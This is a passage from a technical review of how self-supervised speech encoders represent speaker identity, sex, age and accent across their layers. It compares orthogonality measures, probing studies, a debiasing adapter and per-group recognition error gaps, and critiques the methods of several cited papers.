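$z^\top v$ is how far $z$ extends along $v$, so the subtraction removes that component and leaves the rest of $z$ unchanged. They repeated this for all 40 speaker directions and trained linear classifiers on single frames. In a second test, they took the directions from 251 other readers to see whether the method works on speakers whose recordings weren't used to find the directions.

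| Encoder | Speaker error, original | Speaker error, own directions removed | Speaker error, other readers' directions removed | Sound error, original | Sound error, own directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 0.45% | 82.30% | 65.52% | 25.18% | 25.37% |
| CPC-small | 10.21% | 84.69% | 65.08% | 36.47% | 37.20% |
| APC | 15.47% | 85.47% | 69.48% | 36.29% | 36.75% |

(APC predicts the upcoming frame directly, without distractors.)

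Removing the speaker directions from CPC-big's representation turned identifying the speaker from an almost trivial task into a very difficult one, but barely affected identifying speech sounds. This is good evidence that a classifier for speech sounds doesn't need those directions. Some speaker information survived, because the speaker classifier was still right about seven times as often as random guessing among the 40 speakers, which has an error rate of 97.5%.

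The weaker result for new speakers matters more for a product, because its users won't have been in the training set. With 57 directions from other readers removed, the classifier still identified the speaker correctly in about a third of the frames. Removing more than about 50 directions did little more to hide the speakers and began to make speech sounds harder to distinguish.

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, found a similar limit in a more recent encoder. They used linear regression to predict the frames in layer 15 of WavLM Large from the output of a speaker-recognition network, then subtracted the prediction. Accuracy in identifying which of ten new speakers was talking fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

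### Comparing whole subspaces

Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.13 comes from comparing directions one pair at a time, so it could understate the total overlap. If a speaker direction had a similarity of 0.13 to each of 30 sound directions, about half of its squared length would lie in the subspace they span, since 30 × 0.13² is about 0.5.

In their study of single frames, Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues introduced Cumulative Residual Variance (CRV), a measure that avoids this problem. They delete the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one that has the most speaker variance, and after each deletion record how much of the variance between the sound averages is left. They plot this against the share of speaker variance deleted so far, and CRV is the area under the curve. It equals 1 if deleting the speaker directions removes none of the variance between the sound averages.

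The area gives more weight to the directions in which speakers differ most. Suppose two speaker directions hold 80% and 20% of the speaker variance, and deleting one of them removes 10% of the speech-sound variance while deleting the other removes none. CRV is 0.90 if the direction that overlaps with speech sounds is the larger one and 0.98 if it is the smaller one.

They computed CRV for CPC-big, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, a WavLM with more training data, and data2vec. Speaker and sound subspaces were highly orthogonal in all six. In an untrained CPC network, by contrast, the two largest speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two largest sound directions. An untrained HuBERT network reached fairly high orthogonality in its last layers, though still less than the trained encoders, so the network's design seems to produce part of the effect and training the rest. (The wav2vec 2.0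 and data2vec models may have been speech recognisers, for the reason given earlier, but the other four are free of that doubt.)

Within each encoder, layers with higher CRV also tended to be better for identifying speech sounds, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five Transformer models. Orthogonality may not be the cause, because training changes many properties of a layer at once. In the pooled results, accuracy correlated much more strongly with how evenly the sound averages spread across directions (0.94) than with orthogonality (0.54).

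Liu and colleagues suggest that orthogonality arises because any speaker can say any word, so voices and speech sounds vary independently. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* tested this idea using lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. Tones and speech sounds aren't fully independent, since each language permits only some combinations. The dependence is weakest in Mandarin, stronger in Vietnamese and strongest in Thai, and the overlap between the tone and speech-sound subspaces increased in the same order.

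Three languages are too few to prove the rule, but if it holds, accent is a worrying case. A low voice can produce the same vowels as a high one, but an accent consists largely of differences in vowels and consonants, so there is much less reason to expect an encoder to keep accent separate from them.

### Pitch and sex

Sex is a simpler attribute than accent, and some encoders concentrate much of the information about it in a single direction. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged the frames of each recording and applied PCA to the averages. In layer 6 of WavLM Large, the direction of greatest spread tracked both average pitch and the speaker's sex, and the second direction tracked loudness and speaking rate.

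To test whether these directions control the voice or merely correlate with it, they moved every frame of a recording along one of them and converted the result back into sound. Moving along the first direction could set the average pitch anywhere from 100 to 300 Hz, but changed loudness by only about 5 decibels. Moving along the second could set the loudness anywhere from 40 to 70 decibels.

Other attributes were harder to control. The steadiness of the pitch, for example, correlated with the first direction but didn't change systematically when the researchers moved along it. The correlations come from 100 utterances by ten speakers, five of each sex, and the researchers judged the sound quality by listening, without measuring whether a speech recogniser still got the words right. It is also unsurprising that a voice attribute comes first in averaged recordings. *A framework for analyzing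 concept representations in neural models* (2026) reports that, for sex, the outcome of removing the relevant directions also depends on the method used to find them.

*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), by the same three researchers, approximates the frames of each recording as a product, $X \approx CS$, where the content matrix $C$ varies over time and the matrix $S$ is specific to the speaker. The speaker's average pitch was in $S$, and the rise and fall of pitch during the utterance was in $C$. Sex correlated with $S$ but with none of the directions in $C$. Large changes of pitch made through $S$ altered the apparent sex of the voice, while changes made through $C$ did not.

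This arrangement may be less useful than it looks for a task that depends on the words. $S$ multiplies $C$ in this model, so a change of speaker can move different speech sounds by different amounts. An average over all of a speaker's sounds can't show those differences.

### What the averages leave out

Suppose the average vector for speech sound $p$ from speaker $k$ is

$$z_{pk} = m + a_p + s_k + i_{pk}$$

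Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the effect of the sound, $s_k$ is the effect of the speaker across all sounds, and $i_{pk}$ is what is specific to that speaker's version of that sound. Averaging over sounds recovers $s_k$, averaging over speakers recovers $a_p$, and $i_{pk}$ cancels out of both. The orthogonality studies compare the directions of $s_k$ with those of $a_p$, so they do not measure $i_{pk}$.

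Much of an accent is in $i_{pk}$. In the earlier "bit" and "bet" example, the two accents have identical speaker averages, so there are no speaker directions to find or delete, but the recogniser still fails on the second accent.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing a chosen concept from a representation, proves that when all groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, and every linear classifier's output has the same average in each group. If all speakers have the same average vector, so do demographic groups, because a group's average is made up of its speakers' averages. For the same reason, the directions that separate groups should resemble those that separate speakers, as *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) found at layer 10. But a classifier can have the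 same average output in each group and still have very different error rates, as in the "bit" and "bet" example.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this kind of leftover information in image encoders. They used LEACE to erase an attribute from vectors describing photographs of faces, then tried to predict that attribute among photographs with the same label for another task. Across 85 pairs of attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable with all four encoders. The equivalent test in speech would be whether a classifier can recognise the accent from examples of a single vowel after the overall averages for each accent have been made equal.

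There is some direct evidence that dialect affects how well an encoder represents speech sounds. In *Probing in the Wild*, Shang, Weng and colleagues (2026) used recordings of eight regional varieties to test a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Mandarin. They trained linear classifiers to detect articulatory features, such as whether a sound is nasal or made with the lips. The score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. For nasality, it was 0.78 in Beijing speech and averaged 0.58 in the other varieties. For sounds made with the lips, the scores were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64.

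The labels came from an automatic recogniser, which may work better on Beijing speech. Shang and colleagues argue that labelling errors would have affected all the features more evenly. However, the largest gap was for clicks, which hardly occur in Mandarin, so the labels probably explain at least part of the pattern.

### An audit with synthetic voices

In natural recordings, the effect of an accent is hard to separate from the effects of the words, the microphone and the speaker's mood. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, avoided this problem by generating the speech. A Google text-to-speech system read 120 sentences in 24 voices and 10 speaking styles, producing all 28,800 combinations. The voices cover two sexes, three age bands and four accents: General American, Indian, Spanish-accented and Mandarin-accented English.

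They represented each recording by the mean and standard deviation of its frames, and rescaled the space so that the data varied equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. Then they found the eight directions that best separate the sentences and the eight that best separate the voices. To compare these two subspaces they used principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest one between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the eighth. Their measure of leakage is the average squared cosine of these angles:

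$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i, \qquad m = 8$$

Suppose each subspace has only one direction, and the sentence and voice directions are 60 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.5 and Λ is 0.25. If the averages of two groups are a distance δ apart along the voice direction, a classifier that uses the sentence direction gives the groups average scores that differ by δ/2, even when both groups say the same sentences. At 90 degrees the difference would be zero. A difference in scores leads to a difference in errors only when it pushes some recordings across the classifier's decision threshold.

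The table gives results for all ten encoders. "Sentence fidelity" runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the directions that separate sentences vary little with voice and style. The accent gap is the difference in sentence fidelity between the best and worst accents. The last column is the gap divided by the fidelity, calculated here from the published figures.

| Encoder | Training | Sentence fidelity | Λ | Accent gap | Gap as share of fidelity |
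|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | recognition | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.089 | 10% |
| Parakeet | recognition | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.091 | 11% |
| Voxtral-Mini | recognition | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.071 | 8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | recognition | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.074 | 9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | self-supervised | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.046 | 11% |
| HuBERT Large | self-supervised | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.051 | 11% |
| WavLM Large | self-supervised | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.041 | 8% |
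| emotion2vec | self-supervised | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 13% |
| Mimi | audio compression | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.061 | 18% |
| WavTokenizer | audio compression | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.078 | 28% |

The self-supervised encoders have less leakage than the recognition encoders (0.29 to 0.33 against 0.46 to 0.56) and smaller accent gaps. This is weaker support for the wake-word hypothesis than it first appears, because the self-supervised encoders also separate sentences much less well for everybody, which leaves less room for a gap. Relative to fidelity, the accent gap is about the same in both families. The gap between the sexes in recognising speaking style is larger in the self-supervised encoders (0.036 to 0.052) than in the recognition encoders (0.027 to 0.035).

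A single synthesiser produced every voice, so a gap could partly reflect how well that system imitates an accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledged this and checked their results against 60 hours of real speech, where the encoders ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93).

### How much the correlation proves

The paper's main claim is that leakage sets a lower limit on unfairness. In support, it reports that Λ correlates at 0.93 with the measured differences in classifier output between groups, but much of that correlation follows from the definitions.

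The proof considers a classifier direction $w$ chosen at random from the sentence subspace, and a group difference $\Delta$ of length δ chosen at random from the voice subspace. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the projections onto the two subspaces, the average squared difference in output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w^\top\Delta)^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{P_A}{m}\cdot\frac{\delta^2 P_B}{m}\right) = \frac{\delta^2}{m}\,\Lambda$$

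The last step holds because the trace of $P_A P_B$ is the sum of the squared cosines, which is $m\Lambda$. The theorem is therefore an equality unless part of the classifier $w$ lies outside the sentence subspace. Drawing directions from the two subspaces and averaging the squared outputs gives another estimate of $\Lambda$, multiplied by a constant.

Shamsaie and Modarressi reply that the correlation is "an empirical finding", because they computed Λ from angles and the disparity from 4,000 sampled classifier directions and group differences. But sampling doesn't make the two quantities independent. If the samples follow the theorem's assumptions, a high correlation follows from the algebra, and the shortfall from 1 reflects how far real group differences depart from those assumptions.

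The accent gap is a better test, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it rises with Λ. The gap and Λ correlate at 0.94 in the published figures for the ten encoders, but the correlation drops to 0.18 once the gap is divided by sentence fidelity. So the evidence that leakage predicts unfairness depends heavily on whether one measures gaps in absolute or relative terms.

The published numbers are also not fully consistent. After whitening, every direction has the same total variance, which sentences and voices must share. In Whisper's sentence directions, sentences account for 86% of this variance on average, leaving at most 14% for voices. Given Whisper's fidelity of 0.54 for voices, Λ should be at most about 0.41, but the paper reports 0.51. This may be because Shamsaie and Modarressi searched for the best layer separately for sentences, voices and styles, so the figures may describe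 different layers.

### A repair that keeps the voice

Shamsaie and Modarressi also built an adapter, a small network added on top of a frozen encoder, to reduce the leakage. They trained it to distinguish sentences, voices and styles together, and penalized overlap between the directions it uses for each. Every training batch contains an equal number of examples from each of the 24 voices.

On WavLM Large, the adapter cut Λ from 0.29 to 0.08 and the accent gap from 0.041 to 0.019. Fidelity for voices rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, so the voices stayed just as distinguishable.

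They then trained a simple speech recogniser on the output and tested it on real recordings from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus. Word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the accent with the highest error rate and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the one with the lowest. The gap between the two narrowed from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and error did not increase for any accent group.

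It is less clear that the new geometry caused the improvement. Training the adapter without the overlap penalty still narrowed the gap on the Edinburgh recordings to 10.4 points, achieving about half of the full improvement. Keeping the penalty but not balancing the voices lowered Λ almost as far as before, to 0.10, but reduced the accent gap on the synthetic speech only to 0.029. The adapter's training data also included group-balanced portions of labelled speech collections, so the additional accented speech may itself have helped. Unlike the wake-word method, this repair needs voice labels during training.

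### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Speaker and sound information can be nearly orthogonal in WavLM even if voice and sentence information are partly mixed in the same family of encoders, because the studies measured different things. Liu et al. and Mukhtar Mohamed et al. compared speakers with individual speech sounds, frame by frame, while Shamsaie and Modarressi compared voices with whole sentences, using one vector per recording.

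Whitening can also make orthogonal directions non-orthogonal. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If the data vary half as much along the second axis as along the first, whitening doubles the second axis relative to the first, and the directions become (1, 2) and (1, −2). The cosine between them is then −0.6, which corresponds to a Λ of 0.36, higher than for any of the self-supervised encoders. Both spaces are valid, but the original matters for a program that compares distances between vectors, while the whitened space is more relevant to a trained classifier.

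The audit also differs from the orthogonality studies of English in its speakers. It deliberately included four accents, while those studies used audiobook readers and didn't separate them by accent. The same layer could show low overlap for differences between readers and higher overlap for differences between accents. Testing this would require computing CRV and Λ on the same layer and recordings, once for speakers who share an accent and once for speakers who don't.

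## Predicting sex, age, accent and ethnicity from each layer

A layer can be almost useless for identifying speakers and still reveal which groups they belong to. In the earlier example of 1,000 speakers, a layer that kept only their sex raised identification from 0.1% to just 0.2%. The same arithmetic holds for groups of any number and size. Suppose $N$ speakers, with equally many recordings each, fall into $k$ groups, and a classifier knows the group behind each recording but nothing else. In a group of $n_g$ speakers it names the right one $1/n_g$ of the time, and that group supplies $n_g/N$ of the recordings. Its overall accuracy is therefore

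$$\sum_{g=1}^{k} \frac{n_g}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g} = \frac{k}{N}$$

If a layer retained only a speaker's sex, age band (out of five) and dialect (out of eight), it would distinguish at most 2 × 5 × 8 = 80 groups, so the classifier could correctly identify at most 8% of the 1,000 speakers.

Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, found a similar result in a real network. They probed Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that takes in raw audio directly, so it isn't a self-supervised speech encoder. They used recordings of the 462 training speakers in TIMIT, a collection of read American English. A linear probe identified the speaker correctly 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, the last. Random guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time, or 0.43% (2/462) if only the speaker's sex were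 known.

For sex they report macro-F1, a score that counts each group equally and reaches 1 when every answer is right. It peaked at 0.998 in layer 8 and, according to their text, was 0.998 again in the last layer. But their table shows an unbroken run of near-peak scores only from layer 1 to layer 33, so either the score dipped after that and recovered, or the last-layer figure is a mistake. The result at layer 24 is a safer example, because the score for sex was still at least 0.948 there even though the probe for speakers was wrong more than 98% of the time. Chiu and colleagues could also predict sex from every layer of self-supervised encoders.

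### Known speakers and new ones

An encoder could also distinguish speakers without encoding their accents. If it gave each voice an arbitrary vector, like a serial number, a classifier trained on some of these voices could identify each of them, but a new speaker's vector would reveal nothing about that person's accent. A group probe therefore has to work on speakers who weren't in its training data, whereas speaker identification always concerns known speakers.

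*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* is the most direct test of group information in the layers. It covers WavLM in two sizes and two Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pre-trained on English and one on 53 languages. The recordings are short commands to voice assistants, spoken by paid participants, from two collections made for fairness research:

- The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset has 170,000 recordings of 1,038 speakers, with labels for sex, five age bands from 9 to 100, and eight dialect categories. Six of these are regions of the United States, and the other two are for native speakers of Spanish and of Asian languages.
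- Fair-Speech, which Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, has about 26,500 recordings of 593 people in the United States. They reported their own age, sex, ethnicity, socio-economic background and whether they were native speakers of English.

An ordinary linear probe did far better on its training speakers than on new ones. This can happen because a linear classifier with $d$ inputs can divide up to $d + 1$ points into two classes in any way, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. The Large encoders produce 1,024 numbers, and the 1,038 Sonos speakers include those set aside for validation and testing. If each speaker's recordings form a tight cluster, a probe could learn labels randomly assigned to each training speaker and classify every training recording correctly.

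To discourage this, the researchers split the probe into two stages. The first stage, a matrix $M_P$, reduces the averaged vector $u$ to five numbers. Two classifiers then read those five numbers:

$$\text{group scores} = M_C M_P u, \qquad \text{speaker scores} = M_{SID} M_P u$$

The speaker classifier is trained to identify the speaker, but training reverses the sign of its gradient before updating $M_P$. Each update therefore makes the five numbers more useful for predicting the group and less useful for identifying the speaker. The probe is still linear because $M_C M_P$ is a single matrix.

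This doesn't completely rule out memorising. If $M_P$ sends every "heads" speaker to one point and every "tails" speaker to another, the speaker classifier learns only the coin toss, which helps it no more than the speaker's sex would. But a memorised toss doesn't help on new speakers, so any remaining memorising should make the test scores too low.

Speaker identification was almost perfect, even with more than 1,000 speakers. Among the group predictions, only sex came close, although most were better than chance. Part of the gap comes from the difference between known and new speakers, and part comes from the labels. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), much the same team merged Sonos's six American regions into one category and its middle adult age bands into another, because they expected little difference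 within each. A probe for all eight dialects therefore has to separate groups that may hardly differ in the recordings. Rahul and colleagues had the same problem with TIMIT's eight dialect regions, where macro-F1 never exceeded 0.25.

Scores were lower on Fair-Speech. The probes barely detected ethnicity in some encoders and didn't detect it in others, and they did not consistently detect socio-economic background. Fair-Speech has no children and nobody over 65, so it lacks the easiest age contrasts. It also has no speaker identities, so the researchers treated each unique combination of attributes as one speaker, which gave 146 "speakers" instead of 593.

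That kept each real person's recordings in either the training data or the test data, but it made the test harder because every combination of attributes in the test data, such as affluent Hispanic women aged 18 to 22 who are native speakers, was new to the probe. If the reversed gradient also used these made-up speakers, it trained the probe to remove information about combinations that include the attribute it was supposed to predict. The weak result for ethnicity is therefore poor evidence that the encoders lack information about ethnicity.

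### Group information in pre-trained encoders

In the encoders without fine-tuning, the researchers could predict little about any group except sex from the earliest layers. Scores then rose until just before the middle layer, around layer 10 of 24 or layer 5 of 12, and stayed fairly level after that for most groups, except in the final layers of wav2vec 2.0. If the wake-word teacher's frozen encoder behaves the same way, its upper layers would still contain information about a speaker's dialect or native-speaker status, even if they could no longer be used to identify the speaker.

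WavLM Large revealed the most about speakers' groups, and more than the smaller WavLM for most attributes. The wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages revealed about as much as the one trained only on English. That comparison covers only one pair of encoders, but it provides no evidence that more varied training audio makes an encoder less sensitive to speakers' groups.

Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, located the peaks for sex and accent in 24 encoders. By accent they mean which of six languages the speaker grew up with: Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish or Vietnamese. They give depth as a share of the whole stack, averaged over several collections of speech. The self-supervised encoders include these four:

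| Encoder | Depth of best layer for sex | Accuracy for sex | Depth of best layer for accent | Accuracy for accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 12% | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| HuBERT Large | 18% | 94% | 28% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9% | 88% | 28% | 44% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Conformer | 19% | 96% | 32% | 46% |

Accent scores peak at a later layer than sex scores in all four encoders, and in WavLM Large they peak well into the upper half. (*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) also finds the best accent scores for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 near the middle layers.) An encoder's upper layers could therefore lose much of the information that identifies a voice and still be among its best layers for identifying an accent.

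The comparison between encoders is less reliable. According to the paper's list of models, the HuBERT and the first wav2vec 2.0 in the table had already been fine-tuned for speech recognition. Some of the collections also lacked speaker labels, so the same person could appear in both training and test data. The last row, w2v-BERT 2.0, is the most relevant to the wake-word teacher because both models have 24 Conformer layers and learn partly by contrastive training. Accent was easiest to predict from about layer 8 of w2v-BERT 2.0, but this doesn't show how much accent information remained at layer 24.

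### What fine-tuning removes

The main finding of *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* comes from further training the same encoders on a subset of Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. Some learned to transcribe speech and others to identify speakers.

After fine-tuning for transcription, sex and age became much harder to predict from the middle and later layers. Dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status stayed about as easy to predict as before, and native-speaker status sometimes became easier to predict towards the last layers. After fine-tuning for speaker identification, sex and age remained predictable through the later layers, often more so than in the original encoder, while results for dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status hardly changed. For ethnicity this means little, since it was barely predictable from some of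 the encoders before fine-tuning.

The researchers argue that fine-tuning discards information that the new task doesn't need. A recogniser can ignore the pitch of a voice, but it has to account for the accent to identify the right word. This plausibly explains the transcription results. It also fits the effect of adding a penalty on speaker information during fine-tuning, which made sex and age even harder to predict but changed little for the other attributes.

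The account explains the results for speaker identification less well. Fine-tuning on that task didn't make accent easier to predict, even though a person's accent usually stays the same from one recording to the next and so should help to tell people apart. Perhaps pitch and resonance were enough to distinguish the speakers in the fine-tuning data, but the paper doesn't test this.

### "Phonetic" and "semantic" differences

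The paper calls differences in sex and age "phonetic" and differences in dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status "semantic". These names are misleading because phonetics concerns speech sounds, which are most of what makes an accent, while semantics concerns meaning. The paper's examples of semantic differences include pauses and the use of a different sound for the same letter, neither of which changes what a sentence means. Distinguishing voice quality from pronunciation and wording would fit the results better.

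When the researchers averaged only the first second of each recording, they could predict most groups much better than from the last second. For sex, the difference was negligible, and the whole recording worked best. They suggest that this is because the recordings begin with a wake phrase, which lets the probe compare speakers saying the same words. If so, the group can be predicted from how people pronounce identical words, in the same kind of audio that a wake-word detector processes. Such a detector may not be able to avoid dialect information just by ignoring the meaning and choice of words.

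Pronunciation differences of this kind also show up in wav2vec 2.0. Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of words like "test", as speakers of other dialects do to varying degrees. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) took 6,760 examples of reduced and full pronunciations from interviews with speakers in Washington, DC and Detroit. They trained small networks on wav2vec 2.0 Base without fine-tuning, and tested them on speakers who weren't in the training data.

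The networks told reduced from full pronunciations with a typical accuracy of 70% to 80%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer was 5, with a second rise around layer 9 and a moderate decline after layer 10. "Test" means the same thing with or without its last consonant, so this is a dialect feature without any semantic difference. (The experiment doesn't measure group membership, as all the recordings come from one speech community.)

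Mojarad and Tang also found signs that the encoder treats the two pronunciations alike. They trained a network on the "n" of reduced words to tell whether the missing consonant was "t" or "d", then tested it on full pronunciations. Accuracy peaked at 93.5% in layer 9. They conclude that the encoder represents the reduced forms as systematic variants of the full ones, which would help a recogniser. But the network may have relied on recognising the word, because each vector can reflect the surrounding speech and the same words could appear in training and test data.

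One could test the role of wording by giving a classifier only the written transcripts and measuring how well it predicts the group. If a classifier does better with the audio, the improvement must come from how people spoke or how they made the recordings.

### Demographic information in WavLM's final layer

Having everyone read the same text also removes differences in wording. In the Speech Accent Archive, speakers from around the world read the same short English paragraph. Yang, Thebaud and Dehak (2025) used this archive and four other collections in *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings*. They averaged the final-layer output of a frozen WavLM Base+, a 12-layer encoder, over each recording and trained three kinds of neural network to predict the speaker's attributes from it.

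The table shows the best result from the three networks for each attribute, with training and testing on the same collection. Age error is the average difference between predicted and actual age.

| Collection | Training speakers | Test speakers | Sex | Age error | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 1,712 | 428 | 98.4% | 5.2 years | Native language (202 options): 55.7% |
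| TIMIT | 461 | 168 | 98.8% | 4.9 years | Education (5 options): 53.3% |
| VoxCeleb2 | 3,680 | 84 | 99.7% | 5.5 years | |
| L2-ARCTIC | 19 | 5 | 100% | | Native language (6 options): 60.0% |
| Common Voice | 3,158 | 837 | 90.8% | | Country (17 options): 63.0% |

The results for sex make it unlikely that the top layer has lost demographic information. Only the L2-ARCTIC result is weak evidence, because it comes from five speakers. All three networks also scored 60% for native language on that collection, the score they would get by classifying three of the five speakers correctly in every recording and the other two in none.

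Whether the age errors are small depends on the spread of ages in the collection. If speakers were spread evenly between 20 and 40, always guessing 30 would give an average error of five years. Comparing the errors with those of older methods is more informative. On VoxCeleb2, systems based on earlier kinds of speaker vectors were off by more than nine years on average.

Naming the right language out of 202 more than half the time is impressive, and it can't depend on wording because the speakers share a text. The average accuracy is less impressive if a few languages account for many of the speakers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that uneven class sizes pushed predictions towards the majority, but they don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common language.

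Native-language recognition also didn't transfer well. Adding the L2-ARCTIC data to the training set reduced accuracy on the Speech Accent Archive from 55.7% to 35.5%. The researchers attribute such losses to differences between collections. Another likely cause is the imbalance in the combined training set, where L2-ARCTIC's 19 speakers supplied more than 21,000 recordings and the Archive's 1,712 speakers supplied one each.

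### Children's speech

Recordings of adults can't show how encoders represent children, whose voices change quickly with age and whose pronunciation is less consistent. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of wav2vec 2.0 on two collections of children's speech. PFSTAR contains recordings of British children aged 4 to 14, and CMU Kids contains recordings of 76 American children aged 6 to 11. They trained convolutional networks on the wav2vec 2.0 representations to predict a child's sex or exact age in years. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on 26 standard spectral features.

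| Task | Best layers | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy with spectral features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFSTAR, age (11 options) | 5 to 7 | 81.9% to 84.3% | 80.9% |
| PFSTAR, sex | 1 to 4 | 91.5% to 94.6% | 87.6% |
| CMU Kids, age (6 options) | 0 to 1 | 91.6% to 96.8% | 90.0% |
| CMU Kids, sex | 1 to 2 | 93.8% to 96.7% | 88.4% |

The ranges cover the four versions, and layer 0 is the output of the convolutional blocks. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the early layers capture age and sex best, while deeper ones mainly capture linguistic content. Reducing each layer's vectors to between 64 and 384 numbers with PCA mostly raised the scores slightly, to as much as 97.1% for age and 98.2% for sex on CMU Kids.

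All four versions had already been fine-tuned for speech recognition, so the decline in deeper layers can't be attributed to self-supervised training. Fine-tuning would produce this decline if it removed information about sex and age from the later layers, as it did for the adults and older children in the Sonos recordings.

The CMU Kids scores may also be too high. Sinha and colleagues split the recordings 70/30 but don't say whether they kept each child's recordings on one side of the split. With 76 children and 5,180 recordings, a network could identify a child from the training set and predict age from that. Boys and girls of that age have quite similar pitch, so the 98% score for sex is easier to explain by recognition of individual children than by general differences between boys' and girls' voices. The PFSTAR test set has only 129 recordings, and the best age score there is about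 four recordings better than the score for spectral features.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *How Well Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Age and Gender* (Sinha, Kathania and colleagues, 2026), addresses the first problem. It added HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, and repeated the analysis with different children in the training and test sets. The early and middle layers again held the strongest cues to age and sex, and HuBERT encoded age best.

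### From a readable label to unequal errors

As with speaker identity, a layer can contain information about a speaker's group without making a program trained on that layer less accurate for the group. Sex is the easiest attribute to predict in nearly every study, yet programs can perform almost equally well for men and women. Herron and colleagues trained classifiers to identify speech sounds from six encoders fine-tuned for speech recognition. The performance gap between the sexes was under 1% in every encoder, while the gap between native speakers and speakers with Spanish or Asian-language backgrounds was roughly 4% to 8%. Dialect therefore affects this task much more than sex does, even though probes predict these dialect labels less accurately.

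They also distinguish two ways in which an encoder could represent a group badly. The first is a systematic shift, where one group's version of a sound has a different average position from another group's. The second is greater scatter around the same average. Suppose an encoder represents each word as one number, averaging 0 for "bit" and 2 for "bet", and a recogniser puts the boundary at 1. If the values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one accent and 1 for another, the recogniser gets about 2% of words wrong for the first accent and 16% for the second.

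The two accents have the same average, so a linear probe can't predict the accent from it, but a systematic shift between the accents could make this possible. Herron and colleagues found evidence of both scatter and systematic shift in the encoders they studied, and they think scatter is probably the greater obstacle to equal performance.

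## Recognition errors by speaker group at each layer

Only error rates can show whether a layer works equally well for every group. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler et al., 2026) measured error rates at every layer of seven self-supervised encoders: two sizes of WavLM, four Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, and BEST-RQ, a Conformer encoder. For comparison, it included the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained on transcribed speech.

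They froze each encoder and trained two linear decoders on each layer, one to identify the speaker and one to transcribe the speech. They ran every experiment five times. The recordings came from Sonos and Fair-Speech, the two collections of voice commands. They used only Sonos for speaker identification, with 15 recordings from each speaker, because Fair-Speech doesn't include speaker identities. To keep Fair-Speech's training and test speakers separate for transcription, they guessed who was speaking by clustering the recordings, so some people may still appear in both sets.

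Herron, Hjuler and colleagues used a single linear layer as the decoder. It transcribes badly, but they wanted a decoder too simple to develop biases of its own. They argue that any gap between groups must then come from the encoder. This is slightly too strong, because even a linear decoder can pick up bias from the speech it is trained on. In the earlier "bit" and "bet" example, recognition failed for the accent that was missing from the training data. Sonos's balanced training split reduces the risk of such bias but doesn't remove it.

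### How the gap is calculated

For a group $g$, the relative error is the group's average error rate $E_g$ minus the average over everybody, $E$. The gap for an attribute such as age is the mean size of these differences over its $G$ groups:

$$r_g = E_g - E, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} |r_g|$$

Suppose two equally large groups have WERs of 20% and 30%. The average is 25%, the relative errors are −5 and +5, and the gap is 5 points, half the difference between the two WERs. With two groups, the gap is always half that difference, whatever the groups' sizes. If the second group supplied only a tenth of the recordings, the average would be 21% and the relative errors −1 and +9, but the gap would still be 5 points.

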